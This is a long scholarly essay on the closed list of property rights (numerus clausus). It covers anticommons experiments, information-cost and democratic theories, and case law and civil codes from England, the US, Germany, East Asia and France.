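In another version, the researchers told 84 students how much the buyer stood to gain. When the gain was $10,000, five owners asking the average price would have asked for $12,300 in total, so the deal would have failed. Students also paid too little attention to risk. When the project had a 10% chance of success, the five prices added up to about seven times its expected value. But these were opening prices in an imaginary sale, and real owners who ask too much can lower their prices.

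Experiments with repeated offers suggest a milder problem. In Winn and McCarter's *Who's Holding Out?* (2016), a buyer made offers to the owners of two pieces of land that were worthless to the buyer unless bought together. Each round of delay reduced everyone's earnings. Participants lost 18.1% of the available gains through delay and failed deals. Sellers rejected a profitable offer in 22.6% of cases, but 60% of the buyers' final offers were below the most profitable level, so buyers caused much of the trouble. When the buyer could buy a less valuable piece of land elsewhere instead, deals almost never failed and the loss fell to 11.5%. In earlier experiments that allowed several rounds of bargaining, an average of 8.7% of deals failed.

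Vanneste and colleagues argue that an anticommons is worse than a commons because it brings out more selfish behaviour. They asked 258 students to imagine being one of several owners of a forest or an oil well. In the anticommons version, students could charge another owner for permission to use the resource. A price of up to €10,000 was certain to succeed, and the chance of success then fell steadily to zero at €60,000. These students asked for €27,000 to €29,000 on average. In the commons version, students could take money directly from the resource, and its chance of recovering fell in the same way as they took more. They took less than €18,000.

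But on those odds, a price of €30,000 gives an owner the highest expected income. The students with vetoes therefore behaved much as ordinary self-interested owners would. The surprising result is that those who could simply take the money showed restraint.

The experiments show that vetoes can be expensive, but they don't show that the closed list does much to prevent them. As Merrill and Smith point out, the list limits the types of right, not the number of people who hold them. A farmer can leave a field to forty grandchildren as tenants in common, yet the law apparently doesn't recognize a property right in a watch for weekends only, which would involve just two people.

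A defender of the fragmentation theory could answer that the standard forms make it easier to recombine divided rights in a thing. A lease ends, and a joint tenant's share goes to the survivors. In American law, tenants in common can usually ask a court to divide or sell the land. A custom right might have no similar way to end. This may explain some features of the forms, but it's a weak reason for limiting property to a fixed list of them, because the law could allow custom rights on condition that they expire after thirty years.

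Hansmann and Kraakman give fragmentation a smaller role. If A keeps the weekend use of a watch and sells the rest to B, B might later divide that share among ten people, and A would have to deal with all of them. The original price can reflect this risk, but the risk still makes divided rights less valuable, which weakens the case for paying for a register to support them.

### Rudden's doubts about the economists

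Bernard Rudden surveyed the economic arguments in 1987 and was not persuaded that they explained the closed list. In the closing pages of the essay, which Kinsella (2026) reproduces in *to resort to fictions is preposterous*, he argues that a land register can reduce the cost of dealing in unusual rights, as filing did for American security interests. He was also not convinced that long-lasting rights are a special danger, since today's price already reflects their future effects.

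Rudden also cited the trouble people take to get around the list. While finishing the essay, Rudden was buying one of the two flats in an Oxford house. Each buyer took a 99-year lease at a token rent, and the freehold went to a company in which each held a £1 share, an arrangement whose costs Rudden described as "heavy."

Rudden concluded that the economists were wrong and that one of four things must be true. Making the best economic use of every resource may oppress landowners and householders, or freedom to create property rights may be inefficient. If that freedom is efficient, medieval lawyers may have been better than Roman and modern ones, or nobody in any legal system may care enough to improve it.

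This is more compatible with economics than it first appears, because the second possibility leaves room for an economic explanation. Merrill and Smith offered one thirteen years later. The bill for the Oxford flats is good evidence of frustration costs, but it does not measure how much checking everyone else would have to do because of a new form.

It doesn't show how popular a new form would be either. England introduced commonhold in 2002 so that people could own flats outright and manage the building together. According to a summary in Kinsella, fewer than twenty developments use it, because the law is complex, lenders are reluctant and developers make more money from leases.

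### Who has the authority to create a duty?

Rudden's first possibility suggests that the list may protect something other than wealth. Dorfman (2011), in *Property and Collective Undertaking*, argues that the list limits who can make law. If the parties to a contract could invent a property right, they would impose duties on everyone else, which is a power to legislate. Dorfman grounds the closed list in democratic self-government. Private people may trade property rights in existing forms, but they have no authority to add new forms and the obligations that go with them.

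This argument doesn't depend on information costs. Even if a new right were useful and everybody could understand it instantly, its inventors would still have no authority to bind other people. Dorfman also thinks explanations based on the list's good effects fail because the principle is "flatly indifferent" to what a property right achieves. This fits the wartime leases, where courts rejected a sensible bargain without asking how much trouble it would cause strangers. Merrill and Smith can answer that a blanket rule is easier to apply than a calculation in every case.

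Dorfman can answer the obvious objection that private people create duties for strangers all the time. Anyone who carves a chair has made a new thing that everybody else must leave alone, but the carver relies on an existing general rule of ownership, as a couple who marry rely on the law of marriage. Dorfman can accept this and still deny that the carver may invent a new kind of ownership.

The objection from authority is weaker against fancies that mainly affect later buyers than against rights that would burden people who had bought nothing. If B has the weekend use of A's watch, passers-by have to leave the watch alone just as before. The new burden falls on C, who buys the watch from A. If C knew about B's right and paid less because of it, C has at least agreed to the arrangement, and it looks much less like private legislation.

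Democracy is also unlikely to explain where the list came from. Render notes that some version of the list appears in every known property system since feudalism, and earlier in Roman law. Many of those societies were not democracies, and judges developed much of the common law's list. Self-government could still be a good reason for a democracy to keep its list closed.

Other political theories concern what the forms contain. In Render's summary, the American law professor Joseph Singer judges the structure of property law by how well it supports democratic values. By that standard, a properly elected legislature could still adopt a bad form, such as one that gave landlords too much power over tenants. Dorfman's argument is about who may create the forms. Like Merrill and Smith's theory, it favors legislatures, but for a different reason.

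### If information were nearly free

Suppose every printing press had an entry in a public register, where any buyer could immediately find out who held which rights in it, at almost no cost. A printing company wants to sell a neighbouring firm a right to use its press on Sundays that would bind anyone who later buys the press.

Merrill and Smith would expect the law to become more willing to allow this. So would Hansmann and Kraakman, who would see little need to wait for a statute on Sunday rights if later buyers had clear notice. To tell the two theories apart, we would need a case in which rights became easy to verify but stayed hard to understand, such as a register full of long, individually drafted agreements. The verification theory predicts that the law would enforce many of those agreements, while Merrill and Smith's theory predicts much more resistance.

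Render would also expect resistance, because on her account the list exists to limit the total information people have to process. She compares the danger to a lawsuit in which one side sends the other thousands of documents that contain the important fact but are too many to read. If understanding information became as easy as searching for it, this reason for a short list would largely disappear too. Legal scholars are still working on the subject, and Wenjia Zhao's *Information Costs, Economic Efficiency and Complexity* appeared in the European Property Law Journal in 2025.

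Fragmentation would remain a problem. Depoorter and Vanneste's students knew how much the buyer would gain and still asked for too much in total. A register shows who has a veto, but not the lowest price that person would accept. It might even worsen fragmentation by encouraging owners to divide things more often. A lawmaker worried about this could allow one Sunday user but restrict further division, or require the Sunday right to end after a few years.

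Dorfman argues that even if information were easier to obtain, the company and its neighbour would still need public authority to create a new form, though a legislature could give it to them.

Some digital assets may already be close to this situation. *Property Without Law*, by Bechtold, Dari Mattiacci and colleagues, describes how smart contracts, programs that carry out an agreement automatically, can attach custom terms to a digital asset and apply them to each new holder. A shared ledger gives notice of the terms, and nobody needs a court to enforce them. This answers most of the worry about verification. It does not give the people who wrote the terms any public authority, although a buyer who read them first has less reason to complain.

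## Whether a stranger needs to know the form of a right

Merrill and Smith argue that the closed list helps everyone who must respect property, including people who don't want to buy anything. An example from the philosopher of law J. E. Penner casts doubt on this. Someone walks through a car park full of strangers' cars. One car may be leased, another may be security for a bank loan, and a third may belong to a married couple. The walker knows none of this and doesn't need to, because the duty to leave a car alone is the same for all of them.

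### What the list adds for the walker

If the law abolished the closed list and a car owner sold a neighbour a Monday right like the one in the watch example, buyers of cars would have more to check. The walker would have nothing new to find out, because the car would still belong to somebody else on Mondays.

Sarnoff points out in *The Information Costs of Exclusion* (2024) that Merrill and Smith make two arguments about information costs without clearly separating them. The argument about costs to buyers mainly supports the closed list. The argument about costs to people who might trespass supports the exclusion rule, which requires everyone to keep off a thing unless the owner consents. The car park illustrates only the exclusion rule, and a country could have that rule without a closed list.

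Merrill (2012) has since drawn a similar line in *Property as Modularity*, observing that the law standardises rights in the same piece of land to different degrees for different people. Passers-by face one simple rule. Potential buyers, tenants and lenders face a limited set of forms. Insiders, such as co-owners or a landlord and tenant, can arrange their dealings almost however they like. For example, flatmates can decide who gets the larger bedroom and who cooks without anyone outside the flat needing to know.

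The list of standard forms might still protect the walker from more unusual property rights. If one owner could create a right that forbade passers-by to photograph the car, and another could require them to walk round it on the left, the walker would have to check every car for special duties. In a passage that Sarnoff quotes, Merrill and Smith warn that if everyone had to respect custom lists of permitted uses, the information costs "would be staggering".

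They are right about such a system, but the law could prevent it with a much milder rule than a closed list. It could let owners create any right that requires outsiders only to keep off. This would permit the Monday right and rule out the ban on photographs. The walker's interests therefore justify limiting what owners can demand of strangers, but not how many forms of right there are.

### Hiding what happens inside

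*Property as the Law of Things* (Smith 2012) explains why the walker's duty can be so simple. Property is modular, meaning that its parts have a lot going on inside them but only limited connections to each other. The paper's example is a team of smiths making an iron pothook for a team of cooks. The cooks specify the size and strength they need and pay for the hook, and the smiths hand it over. Neither team has to know how the other works, so the smiths can change their methods without disturbing the cooking.

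The exclusion rule similarly draws a boundary around a field, and most of what happens inside doesn't concern outsiders. The owner can grow wheat, keep horses or leave the field empty without consulting the neighbours, and the law doesn't have to list these uses. Selling the field doesn't change what outsiders must do either, as Penner pointed out in reply to Hohfeld. Smith calls cash the most modular property, since a person can get good title to it even from a thief. A shopkeeper therefore has no reason to ask where a customer's banknotes came from.

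In an earlier diagram, which Schroeder and Carlson reproduce, Smith compared this with a world where people settle everything by separate agreements. If each of *n* people needs an agreement with every other, they need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 agreements. Ten people need 45, and a town of 10,000 needs about 50 million. Under the exclusion rule, an owner who wants to let two neighbours cross a field makes two agreements, and everyone else stays out.

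Smith thinks exclusion is only part of property law. Smells and subsidence cross boundaries, so the law adds more specific rules about how people may use their land. Smith calls these rules governance. Smith also thinks keeping people out is valuable only as an easy, rough way to let owners use their things.

Merrill welcomes this account as an improvement on the simpler theory that he and Smith published in 2000, but he has reservations. Neighbours are neither outsiders nor insiders. If a workshop's noise keeps the people next door awake, nobody has crossed a boundary, and a court has to look closely at what happens inside both properties. Merrill regards governance rules for such disputes as a patch on the modular structure rather than a consequence of it. The model also has no obvious place for the ways in which the government taxes land and regulates its use.

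Merrill's deeper reservation is that modularity doesn't account for incentives. A state bureaucracy could divide all resources into modules and put an official in charge of each. Strangers would have as little to learn as they do now, but the officials would not keep what the resources produced. Owners decide how to use their land and gain or lose by the result, so they have a strong reason to use it well. Modularity can therefore explain why strangers' duties are simple, but not why resources belong to private owners.

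### A little information for a lot of people

Smith's 2003 article *The Language of Property* turned the contrast between contract and property into a model of communication. Schroeder and Carlson describe the model in detail before attacking it. It rests on the observation that people who share a background can say a lot in a few words. "It's cold in here" may get a friend to close the window, but someone who knows the speaker less well may need a full request.

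The model's two variables are how much information a speaker conveys per unit of effort and how large the audience is. With a fixed amount of effort, the speaker can convey detailed information to a few people or simple information to many. Contracts can therefore be detailed, but a property right has to reach everyone, so its message must be simple.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a lease takes two hours to read. The landlord and tenant spend four hours on it between them. If a thousand passers-by also had to read it, they would spend another 2,000 hours. If they only have to recognise that a front door belongs to somebody, and each takes a second to do so, they spend less than 17 minutes altogether. The landlord has little reason to save the passers-by this time, because they would be the ones spending it. Smith compared the problem to spam, which is cheap to send and wastes the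 recipients' time.

Schroeder and Carlson find several faults in the formal version, and two of their criticisms are fair. Its budget line compares a detailed contract with a bare duty to keep off, which are different products. The model also implies that landowners gain by telling more people than necessary about their ownership, and it is hard to see why. Schroeder and Carlson are less convincing when they object that "keep off" contains a lot of information because it means that the owner has reserved every possible use. A passer-by can obey without thinking about any of those uses. The graph adds little to the basic idea, which Schroeder and Carlson partly accept, since they agree that a large audience takes more resources to reach than a small one.

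### Learning a rule and applying it

"Keep off unless the owner consents" is easy to learn, but Sarnoff argues that it can be hard to apply. To follow the rule against going through red lights, a driver must also know whether the light ahead is red. The rule is a good one because that is easy to see. "Drive safely" is just as short, but a driver at a junction may struggle to tell whether it is safe to go.

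People generally learn a rule once but apply it every time they act. Suppose a simple rule takes one minute to learn and five minutes to apply each time, while a detailed one takes an hour to learn and one minute to apply. After *k* occasions the simple rule has taken 1 + 5*k* minutes and the detailed rule 60 + *k*. The detailed rule takes less time in total from the fifteenth occasion onwards. This favours detailed rules for things people do often and simple rules for things they do rarely.

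Sarnoff thinks a rule is easiest to apply if it depends on something people choose deliberately, because they already know the answer. Walkers choose where to walk, so they can usually follow a rule about places, even if the boundaries are complicated. A Connecticut deed of 1812 measured one boundary from the stump of "the big hemlock tree where Philo Blake killed the bear". A distant buyer would find this description a nuisance and prefer a regular grid on a map, but Sarnoff suggests that landmarks suit people who are trying not to trespass. They can see trees and streams but not the lines of a grid.

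Making property easier for one kind of stranger to understand can make it harder for another. The bear is perhaps not the best example of this, because the stump would help only walkers who already knew the story.

#### Aircraft, oil and gas

Under an old common-law rule, a landowner owned the air above the land. If courts had applied this strictly, an aircraft would have trespassed on every plot along its route unless the owner had agreed. Before satellite navigation, pilots often couldn't tell which plot was beneath them, especially at night or in cloud. Congress put the airspace under federal control, and most of the boundaries that matter to a cruising pilot now depend on altitude. Pilots choose their altitude and have had good instruments for measuring it since about 1929.

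Merrill and Smith treat overflights as a justified exception to landowners' right to exclude, and in their theory exceptions generally raise information costs. Sarnoff argues that this exception reduced them, which is surely true for pilots. But the law may have changed for another reason. Even if pilots had always known exactly where they were, an airline would have had to buy permission from thousands of landowners, any of whom could have refused.

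Oil and gas flow underground towards a well, so a driller may bring up gas that started beneath a neighbour's land. It is very difficult to tell where a given barrel came from, but the American rule of capture gives the oil or gas to the owner of the well that produces it, so the driller only has to know whose land the well is on. Sarnoff counts this as another limit on exclusion, because the neighbour can't stop the gas from leaving. But the rule still depends on a land boundary, which it uses to avoid the much harder question of where the gas came from, so Smith can reasonably claim it as an example of exclusion too.

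The later history of gas drilling supports Sarnoff better. The rule of capture encouraged landowners to drill quickly and wastefully before their neighbours took the gas. Courts made drillers liable for negligent waste, but a driller might not know in advance which methods were wasteful. States then set minimum distances between wells and, where plots were too small, required the owners to share a well. These regulations are much longer than "don't waste your neighbour's gas", but drillers can follow them easily because they choose where to drill. Somebody still has to discover which methods cause waste, but a regulator can do this once for all drillers.

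#### Premises open to the public

The exclusion rule also depends on consent, which is a state of mind. Penner compared property to a gate with the owner as gatekeeper, so a visitor has to know whether the gate is open. Sarnoff therefore thinks parked cars are a misleading example. People leave cars in public places to store them, and a stranger hardly ever has a good reason to touch one. An old sofa on the pavement is also unattended, but its owner may have left it for anyone to take. Someone who knows the exclusion rule perfectly can still be unsure whether they may take the sofa, just as an AI agent can be unsure whether it may use an unlocked server.

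Most people who arrive at a shop or a university campus have permission to enter. If each owner can set different conditions, many visitors may have to find out what they are. Sarnoff would reduce this work by requiring owners who open their premises to the public to open them to everyone. Visitors would need to know only that the public can go in and what they plan to do there, and they usually know both.

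New Jersey's Supreme Court has moved partly in this direction. It held in 1980 that a private university could not stop people from distributing political literature on a campus open to the public. In 1982 it held that a casino could not exclude gamblers for counting cards, and in 1994 that shopping malls could not exclude people handing out leaflets on social issues. Sarnoff argues that information costs support these decisions, which defenders of exclusion generally oppose.

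Compulsory access probably saves ordinary shoppers little in information costs. Few of them investigate whether they may enter, because an open door and a window display are good evidence that the owner wants customers. The doubt mostly affects people with an unusual purpose, such as handing out leaflets. The law could resolve it and still leave the decision to the owner by requiring a notice of any special restrictions at the entrance. This would be a verification rule of the kind Hansmann and Kraakman describe. Visitors would have to read the notices, but under New Jersey's approach they may have to work out whether a place is public enough and whether their activity qualifies. Information costs alone therefore give only modest support for compulsory access, and the stronger arguments concern free speech and discrimination.

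All these examples concern the exclusion rule. Sarnoff deliberately leaves aside the costs to buyers and takes no position on how many forms the law should recognise.

### Has everyone already received the message?

Schroeder and Carlson think the information-cost theory goes wrong even in the car park. Most people learned as children not to take other people's things, and the rest may fear prosecution. Either way, they have already learned to leave the cars alone. The owners don't have to announce anything to keep their cars, and the walker has no new message to interpret. Schroeder and Carlson conclude that continued possession has no further information cost.

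Schroeder and Carlson use the law of trespass to support this. A person who strays across an unmarked boundary is usually liable, even though the owner did nothing to advertise it. If a boundary were a signal, they argue, ignorance of it ought to be a defence. A fence may help protect the crops, but the farmer would own the field without it.

This explains well why the closed list does so little for the walker. But a childhood lesson is enough only while the rule stays the same. If owners could attach new duties to their cars, people would have to keep learning. Not having to learn more is therefore a benefit of having one standard rule, as we would expect from Smith's theory.

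Schroeder and Carlson also cite Sarnoff for the point that learning a rule takes effort only once. But Sarnoff adds in the same passage that applying the rule takes effort every time people act, which undermines Schroeder and Carlson's conclusion that no further effort is needed. An unmarked boundary is better evidence against that conclusion than for it, because everybody knows not to trespass, but a hiker may not know where the public forest ends and a farm begins. Liability for innocent mistakes adds to the effort by giving the hiker a reason to stop and check.

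Schroeder and Carlson could reply that people need new information only when something changes. They do say that communication becomes necessary when someone wants to alter the existing position, for example by asking to enter somebody's land. This makes their claim more plausible but much narrower. Keeping off an object that obviously belongs to someone else takes almost no effort, but deciding whether an object is abandoned or whether an owner has agreed can still take work. Schroeder and Carlson rely on common experience for what people already know. Experiments would be needed to find out how often people get the less obvious cases right.

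### Permission from the wrong person

The form of a right matters to a duty-bearer who wants to rely on permission. Suppose a farmer's neighbour has a right of way along a track across the farm. People who stay off the farm don't need to know about it. But suppose the farmer lets a delivery driver leave a lorry on the track for the afternoon. The farmer's permission would be enough if no one else had a right in the track, but the farmer can't give away the neighbour's right to get through.

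Merrill describes an easement like this as a small module that links two larger ones. The link causes the driver's difficulty because the farmer is no longer the only gatekeeper. The driver has to know that another right exists and roughly what it covers.

The closed list helps here because once someone mentions a right of way, the driver knows that blocking the track is a problem and that parking in the field beside it probably isn't. If neighbours could create any property right they liked, one of them might have a right to keep the track free of dust on washing days, and the driver would have to read the deed. An alternative, following Sarnoff's approach, is a rule against ever parking on a farm track. Such a rule would be very easy to apply, because drivers know where they park. But it would also forbid parking on tracks that nobody else has a right to use, even if the farmer was happy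 to allow it.

Co-ownership raises a similar difficulty. If two sisters own a house together and one invites a friend to stay, the friend can normally accept without asking who else owns it. But if the same sister asks a builder to demolish the house, the builder should find out whether anyone else owns it, because one co-owner usually can't authorise demolition alone.

Whether a stranger needs to know the form of a right depends on how much they plan to do with the property. Somebody who accepts a lift in a car can rely on the driver's word, but a scrapyard that crushes the car at the driver's request needs to know whether the driver owns it or is only leasing it. An honest mistake may be no excuse because, as Merrill notes, the law generally holds strangers strictly liable, with few defences, for entering land or taking goods without the right to do so.

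These cases weaken the claim that forms matter only to buyers. A builder or a scrapyard doesn't want any right in the thing, but has to know what the person giving permission is entitled to permit. Standard forms make this easier, because a builder who hears a word such as "tenant" knows at once that somebody else has an interest in the building. But this helps far fewer people than the exclusion rule does, and most of them have someone they can ask.

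A stranger who recognises the form of a right may still not know what it allows. Merrill points out that leases come in a few recognised forms but have endlessly varied terms. A tenant may offer someone a spare room, but whether the lease allows lodgers depends on a clause the lodger has never seen. The lodger can ask to read the lease, while a passer-by has no reason to.

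## Court decisions and civil codes: how closed the list is

If courts keep a closed list of property forms, they should reject attempts to create an unlisted right and give its novelty as a reason. Some decisions fit this description closely. In others, the court enforced a right that nobody had treated as property before, or kept to the list but still gave the parties nearly everything they had agreed to.

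### Promises that follow the land

The term "fancies" comes from *Keppell v Bailey* (1834), an English case about an ironworks in south Wales. The tenants of the works had promised the shareholders of a railroad that they and later holders of the works would take all their limestone from one quarry and carry it on that railroad at a set toll. The Baileys bought the ironworks knowing about the promise, then began building a line to a different quarry. The shareholders asked the court to stop them, but Lord Brougham refused. He held that people could bind themselves by contract in almost any way they liked, but could not attach "incidents of a novel kind" (quoted by Merrill and Smith) to land and so bind every later owner. The Baileys' knowledge of the promise made no difference.

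Fourteen years later, another Lord Chancellor enforced a burden that Brougham's reasoning seemed to rule out. Tulk had sold the garden in London's Leicester Square to a buyer who promised that he and later owners would keep it open and free of buildings. Moxhay, a later owner, wanted to build on it. His deed did not contain the promise, but he knew about it. In *Tulk v Moxhay* (1848), Lord Cottenham ordered him to keep the garden open. Such a promise lowers the price of land, and Cottenham thought it unfair that a buyer could pay the lower price and then resell the land for more, free of the promise.

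Judges created a new property right, the restrictive covenant, without a statute, and later judges fixed its content. In the 1880s they confined it to promises *not* to do something, and in 1914 the Court of Appeal decided that only a person with nearby land that benefits from the promise can enforce it against later owners. A buyer who hears the name now knows roughly what to expect.

The courts never extended enforcement to every promise that a buyer knew about. In *Rhone v Stephens* (1994), the owner of a house had sold the adjoining cottage and promised to maintain the part of the house's roof that covered it. The House of Lords held that a later owner of the house did not have to repair the roof, because the promise required someone to act. The court left any reform to Parliament. The decision is hard to explain with Hansmann and Kraakman's verification theory, since a buyer of the house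 could have found the promise in the deeds.

In *Hill v Tupper* (1863), the company that owned the Basingstoke Canal leased Hill some land on the bank and gave him the sole right to put pleasure boats on the water for hire. Tupper, who kept an inn beside the canal, let his customers use boats too, and Hill sued him. Hill lost because the company could not create a new kind of right over its canal that would let him sue outsiders. His contract was with the company, so his remedy was to complain to the company or to sue Tupper in its name.

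Tupper was a duty-bearer rather than a buyer, but the decision did little to reduce his duties, because the company still owned the canal and could have stopped his boats itself. The judges decided only who could sue him. The case therefore fits the car park argument that the closed list does much less for duty-bearers than the exclusion rule does.

Judges can also stretch a form that is already on the list. In 2018, the UK Supreme Court held that the owners of timeshare apartments on a country estate had an easement to use the swimming pool, golf course and other facilities on neighbouring land. An easement must benefit the holder's land, and the court accepted that sports facilities could benefit holiday homes. Hill's right, by contrast, had served his boat-hire business more than the use of his strip of bank. The distinction is fine, and a lawyer in 1863 might well have told the timeshare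 owners that they had no case.

### Heirs and tenants

In *Johnson v Whiton* (1893), a Massachusetts man left a share of his estate to his granddaughter Sarah "and her heirs on her father's side". She and the other grandchildren later agreed to sell some of the land. The buyer worried that this phrase prevented Sarah from transferring full ownership, so he refused to complete the purchase and sued to recover the deposit. Oliver Wendell Holmes, then a judge of the state's highest court, held that nobody can create a new kind of inheritance. The buyer lost because Sarah had an ordinary fee simple and could sell it.

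The buyer's worry is an example of measurement cost. Chang and Smith point out that under a closed list, a buyer who finds an odd phrase in an old deed can treat it as void or as the nearest recognised form. If owners could create any right they liked, the buyer would have to find out whether the phrase had created something new. Holmes's ruling saved later buyers that trouble but disregarded what the grandfather apparently wanted. Merrill and Smith note that critics of the closed list like to quote a remark Holmes made four years after writing this opinion, that it is "revolting" for a rule to have no better reason than its age.

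A lease for the tenant's life is harder to classify, because it resembles both a lease and a life estate. Chang and Smith report that American courts usually treat it as a periodic tenancy or a tenancy at will, although a Minnesota court found a life estate in 1909. *Garner v. Gerrish* (1984) reached the same result as the Minnesota case. Robert Donovan had rented a house in Potsdam, New York, to Lou Gerrish for $100 a month, under a printed lease that let Gerrish end it "at a date of his own choice". After Donovan died, his executor tried to evict Gerrish under an old rule that if the tenant can end a lease at will, the landlord can too. New York's highest court considered the rule a relic of medieval ceremonies for transferring land, and held that Gerrish could stay for life or until he chose to leave.

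The court enforced the agreement as a life estate that the tenant could end early. The decision is more generous to the tenant than the wartime lease cases, but it added no new form to the list.

The UK Supreme Court reached its result less directly in *Mexfield Housing Co-operative Ltd v Berrisford* (2011). Ms Berrisford had fallen behind on her mortgage, so a housing co-operative bought her home and let it back to her from month to month. She could leave on a month's notice, but the co-operative could end the agreement only for stated reasons, such as unpaid rent. It later gave her notice without relying on any of those reasons. English law still required a lease to have a definite maximum length, and this one had none, so the co-operative argued that she had only a monthly tenancy.

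The judges were unhappy with the rule, and Lord Neuberger saw no practical justification for it, but the court did not abolish it. Instead, it found that before 1926 the common law would have treated an uncertain term granted to an individual as a lease for life. The Law of Property Act 1925 turns a lease for life into a term of ninety years that can end when the tenant dies. Ms Berrisford therefore had a ninety-year lease, although neither side had ever mentioned one, and she kept her home.

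This solution would not have helped a company, which has no life by which to measure a lease. In 1992, the House of Lords had considered a strip of shop frontage in London, let in 1930 until the council needed it to widen the road. The road had still not been widened. The judges reluctantly held that the term was uncertain and that the landlord could end the tenancy with six months' notice. English courts continued to apply the rule even when they could see no purpose in it, which suggests that they were following the list rather than weighing information costs in each case.

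### The American Restatement

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, publishes summaries of the law called Restatements, which courts often follow but don't have to. Its 2000 Restatement of Servitudes covers easements and promises that bind later owners of land, and it moved well away from Brougham's approach. Under the Restatement, a servitude is valid unless it is illegal, unconstitutional or against public policy, and a court should interpret it according to the parties' intentions.

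The Restatement also dropped the old requirement that a promise "touch and concern" the land, meaning that it relate to the land itself and not just to the people who made it. Chang and Smith see that requirement as a way to keep complicated private arrangements understandable to outsiders. Under the Restatement, the validity of the limestone promise in *Keppell* would probably depend on whether it restricted competition unreasonably, and its novelty would no longer be enough reason to reject it.

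The Restatement gives parties much more freedom over the terms of a servitude, which is one entry on the list, but some standardisation remains. A servitude is still a known type of right, and later buyers can find it through American land records. The Restatement doesn't allow anyone to invent a new kind of inheritance or lease.

### What the codes forbid and what courts allow

German lawyers have two words for this distinction. *Typenzwang* limits the number of forms, and *Typenfixierung* fixes the content of each form. An owner who creates a wholly new right violates *Typenzwang*, while one who creates a mortgage with strange consequences for outsiders violates *Typenfixierung*. Chang and Smith admit that it can be hard to tell a new form from an altered old one, but a strict closed list forbids both.

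The commentary published with the draft German code in 1888 states that freedom of contract has no place in property law, that people can create only the property rights the law permits, and that the number of such rights is, in Merrill and Smith's translation, "necessarily a closed one".

Germany also has a very reliable land register, so its strictness suggests that the closed list is more than a crude substitute for good notice. Chang and Smith think the list and the register work together. A German registrar has to decide whether a right is valid before entering it, and a short list saves the registrar from studying each new kind of right an owner devises. On this view, registration moves some of the work of understanding rights from buyers to officials.

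German practice has been more flexible with movable goods. The code required a borrower to hand over a thing to pledge it, which is useless to a company that needs its machines. German courts accepted a workaround in which the company transfers ownership of a machine to the bank but keeps using it. The bank's right takes the form of ordinary ownership, so the list stays intact. But limiting the forms did not make this right easier to discover, because it does not have to be publicly registered and a stranger who sees the machine in the factory cannot tell that the bank owns it.

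Under Article 175 of Japan's Civil Code, only statutes can create property rights. Japanese courts have nevertheless recognised several rights from outside the code, including some customary farming rights and a right to use hot springs. Some Japanese scholars reconcile this with Article 175 by reading "statutes" to include customary law. South Korea's code expressly allows custom to create property rights, and its courts have recognised a customary right to keep a building on another person's land and a similar right for graves. Chang and Smith find that courts in the two countries behave in much the same way, despite the opposite rules in their codes.

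China's legislature considered a more open rule and rejected it. Two of the seven drafts of the 2007 Property Law would have protected rights that had the characteristics of property even if no statute named them. The final version adopted a strict closed list. The Civil Code that replaced it in 2021 kept the list closed but added a registered right of residence, which lets an owner give someone a secure home for life. This filled a gap Chang and Smith had described in 2015, and the legislature did it by statute, as the strict principle requires.

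These examples show how hard it is to measure how closed the list is by reading codes. Chang, with Nuno Garoupa and Martin Wells, has coded 170 features of property law in 129 jurisdictions to see which legal systems resemble each other. With such a large data set, researchers can avoid generalizing from a few famous countries. But a researcher who recorded only what the codes say would put Japan and South Korea in opposite groups on this question. The number of countries with a closed list in their codes shows how common the written rule is, which may be quite different from how often courts enforce it.

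### Custom as a way onto the list

On Chang and Smith's account, courts should more readily accept a right that people already use by custom if it binds only a limited group, requires outsiders to learn little, and solves an important problem. A custom that must bind everyone may need simplifying first.

American mining law is a good example of simplification. In the mining camps, a miner who was still searching for minerals had a right to work a "spot" undisturbed. Other miners knew roughly how large a spot was, but a judge or a newcomer did not. When courts adopted the custom, they replaced the spot with the miner's whole claim, which had marked boundaries. Working on every claim was wasteful when exploring for uranium, so uranium companies later wanted the same protection for groups of neighbouring claims while working on only one, but the courts mostly refused.

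Whalers had their own rules about who owned a harpooned whale. In *Swift v. Gifford* (1872), a federal judge in Massachusetts was willing to enforce one of these customs, partly because in practice it would bind only other whalers, not ordinary people who could easily break it without knowing.

Taiwan shows how much official support a new form may need. Taiwanese banks used a mortgage that secures a changing line of credit, although the code at first provided only for ordinary mortgages. The finance ministry asked banks to accept the new mortgage, the government instructed land registrars to record it, and the justice ministry asked the lower courts not to interfere. The new mortgage was only a small change to a familiar form. This fits Chang and Smith's account, but in an authoritarian state, pressure from three parts of the government might explain the mortgage's acceptance even if information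 costs played no part.

Taiwan's "right of de facto disposal" over unregistered buildings is also less of a property right than its popularity suggests, because it does not protect buyers from an earlier seller's creditors, which is one of the main things buyers want from property. The Supreme Court developed the right to decide whether the buyer of an illegal building could demolish it without paying the legal owner. It came to include most of what an owner can do, and the phrase appeared in 3,169 judicial opinions between 2006 and 2011. Suppose A builds an illegal house and sells it to B, who sells it to C. If A then goes bankrupt, A's creditors can have the house auctioned, and C cannot stop them because C's right does not count as property for that purpose.

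Six years after Taiwan's 2009 reform, Chang and Smith found no case in which a court had explicitly recognised a new customary form. They mention a circular problem with custom in connection with China: people avoid an arrangement while its legal status is uncertain, so it never becomes customary.

A private contract can, however, lead to a new form of property. In 1978, eighteen farmers in Anhui province made a contract to divide their commune's land and farm the parts separately. The practice spread across China, and statutes in 2002 and 2007 recognised the farmers' rights as a form of property. People evidently needed the arrangement enough to go ahead without legal protection.

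### France and the open lists

French lawyers have argued for almost two centuries about whether the list is closed. Some think Article 543 of the Civil Code lists the only possible property rights. Others think people can create new ones, but that the formalities usually prevent these from binding outsiders. In 1834, the year of *Keppell v Bailey*, France's highest civil court stated that the code's articles on ownership did not rule out other ways of dividing it, but the statement had little practical effect for a long time.

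The court returned to the question in the *Maison de Poésie* case (2012). In 1932, a poetry foundation had sold its Paris mansion to a society of playwrights and composers but kept the right to occupy rooms on the second floor for as long as the foundation existed. In 2007, the society sued to get the rooms back. The Paris appeal court treated the foundation's right as the code's right of use and habitation, which lasts at most thirty years when an organisation holds it. On that reading, the right had expired in 1962.

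The highest court disagreed, holding that an owner may, within the limits of public policy, grant a property right to a "special enjoyment" of a thing. The parties had meant this right to last as long as the foundation. An English judge following *Lace v Chantler*, the 1944 wartime lease case, would have objected to the uncertain end date. Chang and Smith call the French right perpetual, which is nearly true in practice, since a foundation can last indefinitely. Another French decision in the same year upheld an old right to the trees on someone else's land.

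These rulings go further than anything in the English cases, because the court enforced the right without fitting it into a named form. But the court soon began to add standard features, holding in 2015 that a special right of enjoyment with no stated duration ends after thirty years. If this continues, French law may gain another form whose default terms a buyer can look up, much as English law did after *Tulk*.

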